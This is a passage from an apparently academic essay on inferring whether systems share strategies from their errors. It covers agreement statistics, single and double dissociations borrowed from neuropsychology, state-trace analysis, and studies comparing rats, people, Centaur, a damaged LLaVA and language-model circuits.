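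Some of these shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key. A model that is right where the key is wrong will give the same "wrong" answer however the question is worded. On the three sets of exam questions, between 48 and 60 percent of the models' errors were consistent across rewordings. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables, it was 83 percent. Zhang and colleagues say the exam questions were professionally validated, but they don't say this about FinQA. FinQA's higher figure could still have another cause, since its questions require a number instead of a choice among options.

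In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models had less similar failures. The score was 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 2.40 for two of the weakest models. One possible reason is that programming tests have no tempting wrong options, and their expected outputs came from working programs, so wrong answer keys should be rarer. Differences in accuracy could also contribute, because they limit how high the score can go. If one program fails one test out of ten and another fails three, their score can't exceed about 1.5, even if the first program's failure is among the other's three. So whether stronger models make more similar mistakes may depend on the task and how researchers measure agreement.

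### Which causes can a researcher remove?

Wrong labels are the easiest cause to deal with, because experts can answer the questions again without seeing the key. The researcher should recheck the inputs on which both systems seem to fail and some on which both seem to succeed. Two systems can learn the same labelling mistake from their training data and so appear to be right together, which rechecking only the joint failures would miss.

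Difficulty is harder to remove because the researcher has to estimate it. The researcher can check how often many other systems fail on each input, sort the inputs into groups of similar difficulty, and calculate κ within each group. In the example with hard and easy inputs, κ would fall from 0.36 to zero if the sorting were accurate. With 1,000 inputs, putting 20 hard ones in the easy group and 20 easy ones in the hard group would leave κ at about 0.12 in one group and 0.11 in the other. A small remaining κ may therefore be due to differences in difficulty that the researcher missed.

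The other systems also shouldn't all use the strategy in question, or the adjustment will remove the agreement that the strategy causes, as with the baseline that Tieman and Markou estimated from other models. Ideally, the researcher would estimate difficulty from systems known to use different strategies, but this requires knowing how those systems work.

To reduce the effects of descent and copying, the researcher can choose a reference system from another developer with different training data. This choice depends on what developers disclose, and the case of text-unicorn and Palmyra X shows that different company names aren't enough to establish that two systems are unrelated. Using new questions reduces the effect of memorised answers, but two models may still have learned the same misconception from the same sources.

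Human text is the hardest cause to remove when the reference system is a person. Researchers can't remove everything a finished language model has read about people's mistakes. They can change the bat-and-ball puzzle so the old answer no longer fits, but a model that has read many versions of the puzzle may have learned the usual mistake as a pattern it can apply to new numbers.

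## What does it show when one system fails where the other succeeds?

Neuropsychologists learn how the mind is organised partly by studying what people can no longer do after brain damage. Suppose a stroke patient can't recognise faces but recognises tools and furniture as well as healthy people do. This is a single dissociation, because the damage impaired one task and spared another. It suggests that recognising faces depends on some process that recognising other objects doesn't need.

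Researchers who compare errors argue in a similar way when one system fails on a class of inputs that another handles well. For example, a model might recognise ordinary photographs about as well as people do but be much worse than people at recognising sketches. The two arguments correspond as follows.

| In neuropsychology | In error comparison |
|---|---|
| The patient | The system that fails (the model) |
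| Healthy people | The system that succeeds (people) |
| The impaired task (faces) | The special class of inputs (sketches) |
| The spared task (tools) | The ordinary inputs (photographs) |
| Conclusion: the tasks need different processes | Conclusion: the systems use different strategies |

The argument is weaker when applied to a model and a person. A neuropsychologist can assume that the patient's mind worked much like other people's before the stroke, and so can attribute the difference to the damage. A model and a person have no such shared starting point, so they may differ in vision, memory and knowledge as well as in strategy, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

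### The capacity explanation

Even in neuropsychology, a standard objection to a single dissociation is that the failed task may just be harder. Faces resemble each other more than tools do, so mild damage to a single process that recognises both could leave a patient able to recognise tools but not faces. Similarly, when one system fails where another succeeds, the failing one may use the same strategy with less capacity. It may pick up less detail, retain less or make more slips, and the special inputs may be the ones hard enough for these limits to cause failure.

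A change can affect both systems equally even when their percentages fall by different amounts. Suppose people recognise 99 percent of ordinary photographs and 96 percent of blurred ones, while a model recognises 80 percent and 50 percent. People lose 3 percentage points and the model loses 30. But in log odds, the scale that Xu and colleagues used for distorted images, people fall from 4.60 to 3.18 and the model falls from 1.39 to 0, so both lose about 1.4. A common formula in educational testing sets the log odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty. By that formula, the blur made the photographs harder by the same amount for both, and people still recognised most of them because their ability was higher.

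In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers who study language models often overlook such explanations. They describe an experiment in which people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several embedded clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper embedding.

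A reasoning model may also fail a problem with a short chain of thought and solve it with a longer one, as Millière and Rathkopf point out. In that case, the first failure didn't reflect the limit of the model's ability. But the later success doesn't show that the model used the same strategy both times, since answering at once and working through the steps may be different procedures.

### Nested errors

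The capacity explanation is hardest to dismiss when errors are nested, meaning that the weaker system fails wherever the stronger one does, and on other items too. For example, the stronger system might fail on 100 of 1,000 images, and the weaker one on those 100 and 200 others.

| Difficulty | Stronger system | Weaker system | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | Right | 700 |
| Medium | Right | Wrong | 200 |
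| Hard | Wrong | Wrong | 100 |

One system fails on the 200 medium images and the other succeeds, which is a single dissociation. But we can explain all 2,000 answers in the table by assuming that each image has a difficulty, each system has an ability, and a system succeeds when its ability exceeds the image's difficulty. The two systems could therefore be using the same strategy.

κ is only 0.41 here, which could be mistaken for evidence that the systems work differently. In fact, it is the highest κ possible at these accuracies. Errors are nested exactly when κ reaches its cap, as with the two missile-defence programs from Virginia and California.

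A few exceptions don't rule out a single scale, because systems sometimes make errors by chance. Suppose the stronger system fails on a certain kind of image 10 percent of the time and the weaker one fails 40 percent of the time, independently. The stronger system will fail where the weaker one succeeds on 6 percent of those images. To rule out a single scale, we would need inputs on which the stronger system reliably does worse than the weaker one.

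Nested errors don't show that two systems use the same strategy, either. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position failed when researchers moved the shapes. A person who looks at the shapes would make no mistakes on those pictures, so the person's errors are nested within the network's even though their strategies differ. A perfect system's errors are nested within every other system's, so nesting is very weak evidence of a shared strategy when one system is nearly perfect.

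### Rats and people

*A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 rats with 45 people on the same visual task. Each trial showed two computer-generated objects. The correct one had a base that curved inwards and three spheres in a horizontal row. The other had a base that bulged outwards and spheres in a diagonal row. After training, the researchers tested new pairs in which the objects were rotated, moved, shrunk or lit differently. They rewarded the rats at random on these pairs, so the rats couldn't learn the answers from the rewards.

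People were right on 94 percent of the test trials and rats on 62 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. This gap alone is weak evidence about strategy, because the rats had also done worse in training (78 percent versus 93 percent). Schnell and colleagues suspect that the rats were less motivated or more easily distracted.

The researchers designed two of the nine tests to be more informative. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of AlexNet, whose early layers respond to simple features and later layers to more complex ones. They then searched for pairs of objects that the classifiers could tell apart using the early layers but not the late ones, and for pairs with the opposite pattern. Rats scored 65 percent on the pairs that suited the early layers and 56 percent on those that suited the late layers. People did better on the pairs that suited the late layers.

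The rats also seemed to use brightness. In the original training pair, the wrong object was the brighter one. Across the 287 test pairs, the rats' accuracy correlated at 0.39 with how well a pair preserved this brightness difference. For people, the correlation was −0.12.

If rats were just worse at the same task, the pairs they found hard should also have been harder for people. The correlation between the two species' accuracies was only 0.18. Noise in the data would have limited it to about 0.60 even if their true difficulties had matched perfectly, so the noise-corrected correlation is about 0.3. People's high accuracy could have weakened the correlation somewhat, but a difference in ability alone explains these results poorly.

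Poor eyesight is a better rival explanation because it affects some pairs more than others. Losing fine detail could make some pairs very difficult while hardly affecting pairs that differ in overall brightness. Rats and people might then find different pairs hard even if they used the same strategy. In the assessment published with the paper, eLife's editors found the evidence for a difference convincing but said it was unclear how much of the difference the rats' lower visual acuity could explain.

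Schnell and colleagues tried to prevent this problem. They showed people each pair of objects for only three frames of the screen (about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary monitor), to the left and right of where they were looking, and then covered the objects with visual noise. An earlier study found that people's acuity under such conditions was not significantly better than that reported for rats. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that their acuity was equal. The participants also used their own computers, so their screens and viewing distances probably varied.

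The difference in strategy still seems likely, given the rats' use of brightness and their opposite results on the two specially designed tests. The rats' actual strategy is less clear. All of AlexNet's layers together explained only about 10 percent of the variation in the rats' accuracy across pairs, compared with 25 percent for people.

### A misleading instruction for Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments, written out as text. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the participant saw and which key they pressed on each trial. In one experiment, participants learned which trees grow best in each of two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it.

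Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur used the instructions. In the four tasks where it had predicted people best, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the character J, regardless of the rest of the text, and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported the order as "Please choose option A.") They then measured the probability Centaur gave to the keys that the original participants had pressed.

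A model that obeyed the order should do very badly on this measure. Suppose it gives J a probability of 99 percent on every trial, but the participant pressed J half the time and another key the other half. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participant's choice, would be about 2.3. Giving each key 50 percent would result in a loss of 0.69. But Centaur still predicted the participants better than specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks. It did worse than with the original instructions, so the change did have some effect.

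Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also blame its limited language comprehension, which is closer to a capacity explanation. A model could ignore an instruction because it can't understand it, or because it learned in training that the participant's earlier choices are a better guide. Their results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

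Obeying the order may also not be the intended strategy. The altered transcript contains an order to output J, followed by a record of someone who often presses another key. Centaur's task is to predict that person's next choice. An intelligent reader with the same task might conclude that the person is ignoring the order, and predict accordingly. The first choice in each session would be a cleaner test, because no earlier choices contradict the order.

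Nobody has shown that people would pass the test, either. Liu and Ding report no experiment in which people read the altered transcripts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a similar objection to the original research on Centaur, which compared a model that read text with people who had taken part in the original experiments. In terms of our table, we have no results for the healthy people and have to assume how they would have done.

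*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compared Centaur with a human standard on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. When Centaur generated its own choices, it stuck with the old rule much more often than people do. It may have been continuing a pattern in its earlier choices, or using feedback as people do but less effectively.

Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's test when the article appeared. Their later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), bears on the test only indirectly. It reports that Centaur's training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. This makes it unlikely that Centaur merely memorised its training tasks, but it doesn't show that Centaur follows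 instructions.

Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, have also built a much smaller model that learned only from transcripts of experiments and had no other knowledge of language. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they report that it predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The smaller model had already learned from other sessions of all 62 studies, which may not be true of Centaur. Still, its success suggests that a model can predict these choices well without much language comprehension.

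The most direct response to Liu and Ding came from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models in much the same way as Centaur. They then tested eight of them on transcripts from 27 experiments after removing parts of the text. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (ln k − loss with the altered text) / (ln k − loss with the original text).

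Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the loss from guessing. Retention is 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

| Text given to the model | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with what participants saw and the feedback replaced by vague placeholders | −0.12 |
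| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But the models needed information about what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, so patterns in past choices can't explain most of their success. A model that has only lost useful information should perform at the level of guessing, with a retention of about 0. These models had negative retention, which is worse than guessing, so the unfamiliar text may have disrupted them as well as depriving them of information.

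### Controls that weaken the capacity explanation

An eye test shows how a researcher can separate strategy from capacity. Suppose two patients score 100 percent on an optician's usual chart, one by reading the letters and the other by reciting them from memory. If only the second patient fails on a new chart, poor general ability is an unlikely explanation, because the two did equally well on the usual one.

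We can apply the same reasoning to the two networks that Li and colleagues trained, one to rely on shape and the other on texture. They had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the shape-trained network's advantage on sketches probably doesn't come from greater general ability. But the texture-trained network could still have a more specific weakness that ordinary photographs don't reveal.

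To look for a specific weakness, the optician can make the letters smaller in steps. If the short-sighted patient reads in the same way as someone with good eyesight, their accuracy should fall in a similar pattern, but the short-sighted patient's should start falling at a larger size. They should also tend to confuse the same letters when their accuracies match, though each reaches that accuracy at a different size. The patient who memorised the chart would get every letter right at every size. A researcher can make the same comparison with images by increasing blur or noise in steps.

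Another control is to give the stronger system the weaker one's handicap. Schnell and colleagues limited how well people could see the objects, and added noise to AlexNet's input until its training accuracy was close to the rats'. A further experiment could show people the images without any of the detail that rats can't see. If people then had trouble with the same pairs as rats do, eyesight would be enough to explain the difference. But people who can't see the shapes might start choosing by brightness, and they would then resemble rats because the handicap had changed their strategy.

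The new chart is most informative if its letters are large. Anyone who is really reading will find them easy, so poor eyesight wouldn't explain a failure. Moving the stars and moons was a good test for the same reason, since a star is just as easy to recognise by its shape in another corner.

It can be hard to tell whether a change leaves the task easy. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did well with the ordinary alphabet but worse when researchers shuffled it. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which those models did badly without tools. If they are right, shuffling made the puzzle harder for the models even if they were using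 the intended strategy.

Liu and Ding's order to output J is a good choice in one respect, because following it takes almost no computation. To complete the test, researchers would need to give people the same altered transcripts and ask them to predict the next choice, as Centaur was. If they also predicted that the participant would keep ignoring the order, Centaur's failure to choose J would no longer distinguish it from people.

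## What does it show when each system fails where the other succeeds?

In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a way around the main weakness of single dissociations. Damage to the brain's temporal lobes can make it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, which may just mean that sight is easier to disrupt. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that Teuber wanted a second patient with damage elsewhere who had trouble with touch but not with sight. He called the two results together a double dissociation and described them as "what is needed for conclusive proof."

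Two patients with memory problems show why people found this persuasive. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. The leading theory of the 1960s explained this easily. It held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so HM could have lost something needed only for the last step. But the theory also implied that anyone with poor short-term memory would have poor long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a case was "theoretically impossible."

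The same reasoning applies to error comparison. Suppose system A gets 90 percent of sketches and 60 percent of photographs of materials right, while system B gets 60 percent of the sketches and 90 percent of the photographs right. If the systems differed only in ability, A's higher score on sketches would mean that A is more able, and B's higher score on photographs would mean that B is. Both can't be true, however hard the two classes are. The capacity explanation from the last section therefore fails, because no single scale of ability and difficulty can produce these results. This argument assumes that more ability never lowers accuracy on either class.

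Which scores we compare also matters. Suppose a system scores 95 percent on sketches and 80 percent on materials with mild blur, but 30 and 50 percent with heavy blur. A single scale explains these scores, because accuracy on both classes falls as blur increases, steadily for materials and abruptly for sketches. They still look like a double dissociation, because sketches go from being the system's better class to its worse one. Shallice pointed out this problem in a 1988 book. To avoid it, each patient has to do better than the other on one of the tasks. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) add in *Wanted* that a patient's scores on the two tasks should differ significantly before anyone calls the result a dissociation.

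### How a single process can produce crossed results

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. This can happen if whatever improves performance on one class of inputs worsens it on the other.

For example, suppose two copies of a program give every scan the same score for signs of a tumour, but use different thresholds for reporting one. Copy A has the lower threshold and is right on 90 percent of the scans with tumours and 60 percent of the healthy ones. Copy B has the higher threshold and is right on 60 percent of the scans with tumours and 90 percent of the healthy ones. These are the same percentages as before, but the copies differ only in their thresholds.

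Someone who sees only the answers could still notice this. B misses every tumour that A misses, and A raises a false alarm on every healthy scan where B does. So the errors are nested within each class, though crossed overall.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger test called reversed association, which needs at least three results. Accuracy on the two classes has to rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Suppose copy C receives scans so blurred that it is right only half the time on each class. A is more accurate than C on both classes, but compared with B, it is more accurate on one and less accurate on the other. Moving the threshold alone can't produce this pattern, because it always improves accuracy on one class at the expense of the other.

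But A, B and C are all the same program. The reversed association shows that at least two things vary, in this case the threshold and the blur, but not that the strategy varies.

Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, show how these conclusions depend on the assumptions. If strengthening a process always moves accuracy on a given class in the same direction, a reversed association rules out a single process. If we also know that strengthening it raises accuracy on both classes, crossed scores are enough to rule out a single process without a third result. This second assumption is reasonable for blur or poor eyesight, but not for a threshold.

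They also correct a claim by Dunn and Kirsner that reversed association requires processes that vary independently. Suppose accuracy on one task depends on the sum of two processes, p1 + p2. Suppose also that strengthening p1 weakens p2, with p2 = −p1². The sum is then p1 − p1², which rises until p1 reaches 0.5 and then falls. If a second task improves steadily with p1, the two tasks will show a reversed association even though p1 completely determines p2. This could happen in a network if training that strengthens one ability gradually weakens another.

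### Plotting the results

State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends this idea to many conditions. The researcher plots accuracy on one class against accuracy on the other, with one point for each system in each condition. If only one thing varies, such as ability, the points should fall on a single curve.

The plot below shows three imaginary systems. Capital letters are results on clear images, and small letters are results on blurred ones.

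```
Materials
(% right)
  90 |           B
  80 |
  70 |   b
  60 |                       A
  50 |                   D
  40 |               a
  30 |           d
     +---|---|---|---|---|---|
        40  50  60  70  80  90
          Sketches (% right)
```

A and D lie on the same rising line, so D could just be a weaker version of A. B lies on a different line. Blurring the images moves A down its own line but no closer to B's, so a difference in visible detail doesn't explain why A and B differ.

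Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, warn that such plots show how many things vary, not how many separate systems are involved. They illustrate this with a standard model of how people sort objects into categories. One parameter sets how well the model tells objects apart, and another sets how it divides its attention among their features. When they varied only the first parameter, the points fell on one rising curve. When they gave two groups the same model but different attention settings, and varied the first parameter within each group, the points fell on two curves.

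When only the attention setting varied, the points followed a curve that rose and then fell. A single parameter can therefore produce a reversed association if it doesn't always move accuracy in the same direction. We need enough conditions to tell whether the points follow one bent curve or two separate ones. Three points are too few, because we can always draw a single curve through them.

A difference in attention may be exactly what matters to someone asking whether a model uses the intended strategy. If A attends to outlines and B to texture, most people would say that they recognise objects differently, even if the same equations describe both. The plot can show that A and B differ in something other than ability, but we still have to find out what that is and decide whether it counts as strategy.

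### Damaging a single network

Another objection to double dissociations comes from experiments on artificial neural networks. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a network that he and Shallice had built to study deep dyslexia. People with this disorder make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*).

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes the experiment and the two patients whose results it imitated. CAV could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW could read 13 percent and 67 percent. The obvious explanation is that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

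Plaut's network had no such modules. It learned to turn the letters of 40 words into sets of features that represented their meanings, and then to turn those meanings into sounds. Some "clean-up" units helped to correct meanings that were slightly wrong. When Plaut removed connections leading from the letters, the network did worse mainly on abstract words, but when he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning, it did worse mainly on concrete words. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones and relied more on the clean-up units.

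Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module." The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so it isn't surprising that damaging them has different effects. That may justify the inference for neuropsychologists, who want to know about the parts of one system. It doesn't help much with comparing strategies, because two copies of Plaut's network with different damage would fail on different words even though they had learned to read in the same way.

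McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, give a similar example with a network that produces past-tense forms. Deleting connections mostly harmed irregular verbs, such as "went," while a simulated hearing problem mostly harmed regular verbs because the network couldn't perceive their endings properly. A researcher comparing the two damaged versions might conclude that one used a rule and the other used memory.

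Opposite problems can even come from the same type of damage in the same place. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) built a simpler network that connected letters directly to meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, almost all the copies did worse on concrete words.

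This result is weaker evidence against double dissociations than it may seem. Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as having a selective problem if its errors were larger for one kind of word, even if the difference was not significant. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, a few are likely to have larger errors for the other kind by chance. Bullinaria also found that double dissociations in small networks often disappeared in larger ones, where no single unit mattered much.

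### Shallice's defence of the method

Shallice never thought a double dissociation proved that separate modules exist. His 1988 book gives the example of two patients with blind spots. One sees perfectly 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the opposite problem. Their deficits are no reason to conclude that the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. Shallice complained that researchers had begun to treat the step from a double dissociation to separate subsystems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference."

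He still valued double dissociations because, when each patient does better than the other on one task, the results can't be explained by different amounts of damage to a single resource. Davies similarly defends the method as inference to the best explanation, in which scientists favour the available theory that best explains the evidence, knowing that a better one may turn up. KF's memory was very hard to reconcile with the idea that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, though it didn't prove any particular theory right.

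A double dissociation also doesn't show how much the two mechanisms differ. Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks could dissociate even if their mechanisms overlapped almost completely, because damage to the small parts they don't share would be enough.

Shallice's defence supports ruling out the theory that A and B use the same strategy and one is just better at it. But their crossed scores could still come from differences in threshold, damage or knowledge. For example, the two photograph-labelling programs follow the same procedure and differ only in whether their stored examples are indoor or outdoor, yet they show a very clear double dissociation. A researcher needs some reason to reject explanations like these before concluding that A and B use different strategies.

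### Crossed errors from noise

Researchers who compare errors trial by trial may also find crossed errors without first choosing two classes of inputs. A and B might each recognise some images that the other misses. But a noisy system will produce the same pattern if we run it twice on the same images.

Suppose a system recognises 500 images 90 percent of the time and another 500 images 10 percent of the time. If we run it twice on all 1,000, we should expect about 90 images that only the first run gets right and 90 that only the second gets right. If we found the same numbers when comparing A with B, they would not be evidence that the two systems differ.

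We selected those first 90 images because the first run got them right and the second got them wrong, so this difference doesn't make them a class that suits the first run. About 45 would be images that the system usually recognises, and the rest would be ones it usually misses. If we repeated both runs, each would get about half of the 90 right.

To avoid this mistake, the researcher can run each system several times and use some of the runs to find images on which A does better and images on which B does better. The researcher can then use the remaining runs to check whether the difference is real. There should be clearly more crossed errors between A and B than between two runs of A or two runs of B. If a system always gives the same answer to the same image, repeated runs add no information, so the researcher needs new images of the same kinds.

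Small classes cause a similar problem. Suppose two systems each have a 75 percent chance of recognising any image, and we test them on two classes of ten images. About 2 percent of the time, each system will beat the other by at least 30 percentage points on one of the classes. A researcher who tries 50 unrelated ways of dividing up the images therefore has about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one such result. It is much better to choose the classes in advance, for example by picking ones on which rival strategies should produce opposite results.

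### When the researcher finds no dissociation

A double dissociation that survives these checks counts against a shared strategy. Not finding one supports a shared strategy only if the test could have detected a difference. The network that told stars from moons by their position would give the same answers as one that used shape, as long as the shapes stayed in their usual places. Testing both on more pictures like these wouldn't strengthen the evidence for a shared strategy.

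Suppose a test finds a dissociation 80 percent of the time when two systems use different strategies and 5 percent of the time when they use the same one. Finding a dissociation then multiplies the odds that the strategies differ by 16, and finding none cuts those odds to about a fifth. But if the test finds a dissociation only 10 percent of the time when the strategies differ, finding none barely changes the odds, because that result is almost as likely when the strategies differ (90 percent) as when they are the same (95 percent).

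A test can be insensitive because both systems are so accurate that neither makes many errors, or because there are too few images. The researcher can check the test on two systems that are known to differ, such as the shape-trained and texture-trained networks of Li and colleagues. If it doesn't distinguish those, its failure to distinguish A from B is only weak evidence that A and B are alike.

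### Comparing language models with people who have aphasia

In 2026, two studies by overlapping teams compared a damaged language model with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Both studies damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, by adding random noise to some of its weights.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, wanted to relate LLaVA's errors to damage in the human brain. Using data from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion, they built a statistical model that uses the proportions of different errors to predict which brain regions are damaged. They then applied it to the error proportions of thousands of damaged versions of LLaVA to predict a hypothetical brain lesion for each version.

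For each version, they found the five patients with the most similar error proportions and compared their real brain damage with the imaginary lesion. The match was closer than it was for randomly chosen patients in 67 percent of the naming conditions and 68 percent of the sentence conditions. The improvement was usually small, and the correlation rose by an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

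This probably tells us little about LLaVA. The imaginary lesion depends only on the error proportions, and the statistical model learned from patients how those proportions relate to brain damage. A made-up set of proportions would probably also produce an imaginary lesion resembling the real lesions of patients with similar proportions. The same problem affects the apparent double dissociation inside LLaVA, where versions with many errors of meaning were assigned lesions in different regions from versions with many errors of sound. The link between errors and brain regions came from the patients.

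Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the match doesn't imply the same mechanism. They note, for example, that a patient may give no answer because they can't retrieve a word, while LLaVA may give none because the noise has disrupted its text generation as a whole.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) examines whether LLaVA and the patients had trouble with the same pictures, which is a better question for our purposes. The study compared the damaged model with 88 patients on 175 pictures, repeating the damage with 50 sets of random noise, for a total of about 37 million naming attempts.

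People seem to choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA also has to choose among words, but it produces pieces of text rather than sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that LLaVA would make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat," on the same pictures as patients. They didn't expect the same overlap for similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat," or for invented words that sound nothing like the right one. The table shows the rank correlation between patients and LLaVA across the pictures.

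| Type of answer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No answer | 0.42 |
| Related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Invented word that sounds similar | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | 0.32 |
| Real word that sounds similar | 0.11 |
| Invented word that sounds unrelated | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not significant, as predicted. Rarity doesn't explain this, because patients made similar-sounding word errors more than twice as often as errors of meaning. The prediction left open what would happen with invented words that sound like the right one.

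This is a single dissociation, since the model matches patients on some types of error and not on others. For a double dissociation, we would need another model that matches patients on errors of sound but not on errors of meaning. The single dissociation is also uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps with the one for similar-sounding words (about −0.04 to 0.26). Yang and colleagues emphasise that their results barely changed across the 50 sets of noise, but every set used the same pictures and patients, so we can't tell from this whether the difference would appear with new ones.

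The matches are also weak evidence that LLaVA names pictures as people do. The patients and LLaVA both had trouble with "stethoscope" and "microscope," which may just be hard words. When Yang and colleagues excluded failures to answer, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the same as LLaVA's. They found correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 in correct answers for four other models, but left open whether those models would show the same difference between errors of meaning and errors of sound.

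### Separate circuits for grammar and reasoning

Language models became good at grammar before they became good at reasoning. A single dissociation like this could mean that they use separate mechanisms for the two, as the human brain seems to, or just that reasoning is harder. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked inside five models for separate mechanisms.

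They chose five "formal" tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are," and five "functional" ones, such as naming the capital of France. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. They tested each circuit by replacing the activity everywhere else with activity from a different input, such as "The key on the cabinet," and required the circuit to preserve at least 85 percent of the model's performance. On average, the circuits contained between about 1 and 3 percent of the model's connections.

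Circuits for different formal tasks shared few connections, but they should share many if models had one mechanism for grammar and another for reasoning. The typical overlap, meaning shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit, was 0.15 between two formal tasks. It was 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional one.

The results differed when Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another task. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it preserves none of the model's performance.

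| Tasks | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit performs which task |

This is closer to a double dissociation, because circuits of each type do better on their own type of task than on the other. But they don't do well on other tasks of either type. A circuit for one formal task typically preserves only 11 percent of the model's performance on another formal task. The formal tasks grouped together more clearly when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections. Their results suggest that formal tasks share something that functional tasks lack, but not that these models contain a single mechanism for grammar.

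## Do shared errors go with a shared mechanism where both can be checked?

The most direct test of error comparison is to measure how closely two systems' errors agree, then look inside both to see whether they work the same way. Few studies have done this. When one system is a person, researchers can only look inside the other.

### Everyday reasoning in people and language models

For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short problems about everyday events and tested 142 people and 46 language models on them. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say where the painting is now. It is still north of Ali, but people got problems of this kind right only 58 percent of the time. That rose to 64 percent when the problem mentioned something distant, such as a city.

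For each problem, Studdiford and Lupyan measured how far Gemma 4 12B's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the wrong one, and compared this with the share of people who answered correctly. The problems fell into 11 categories, each with two question formats. Across the resulting 22 groups, the correlation (not a κ) between the two measures was 0.89.

The figure of 0.89 somewhat overstates the match between models and people, because Gemma 4 12B fitted the human data best and averaging over groups hides what happens on individual problems. On a second set of 96 problems, built from a few scenarios by swapping details that shouldn't matter, the correlation was 0.40. Still, in 15 of the 22 groups, Gemma agreed with individual participants as well as they agreed with each other. The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent,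 while people got 71 percent and Gemma got 61 percent.

People's errors weren't just slips, since a second group that saw some problems twice had accuracy that correlated at 0.60 between the two occasions. But some of these answers may not have been errors. In one problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79 percent of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the problem was about stew instead, fewer than 1 percent gave the correct answer. People presumably know that stew cools too, but they may have assumed that Ali was heating it, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. If so, they reasoned sensibly about a different situation from the one the researchers had in mind.

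### Patching and removing attention heads

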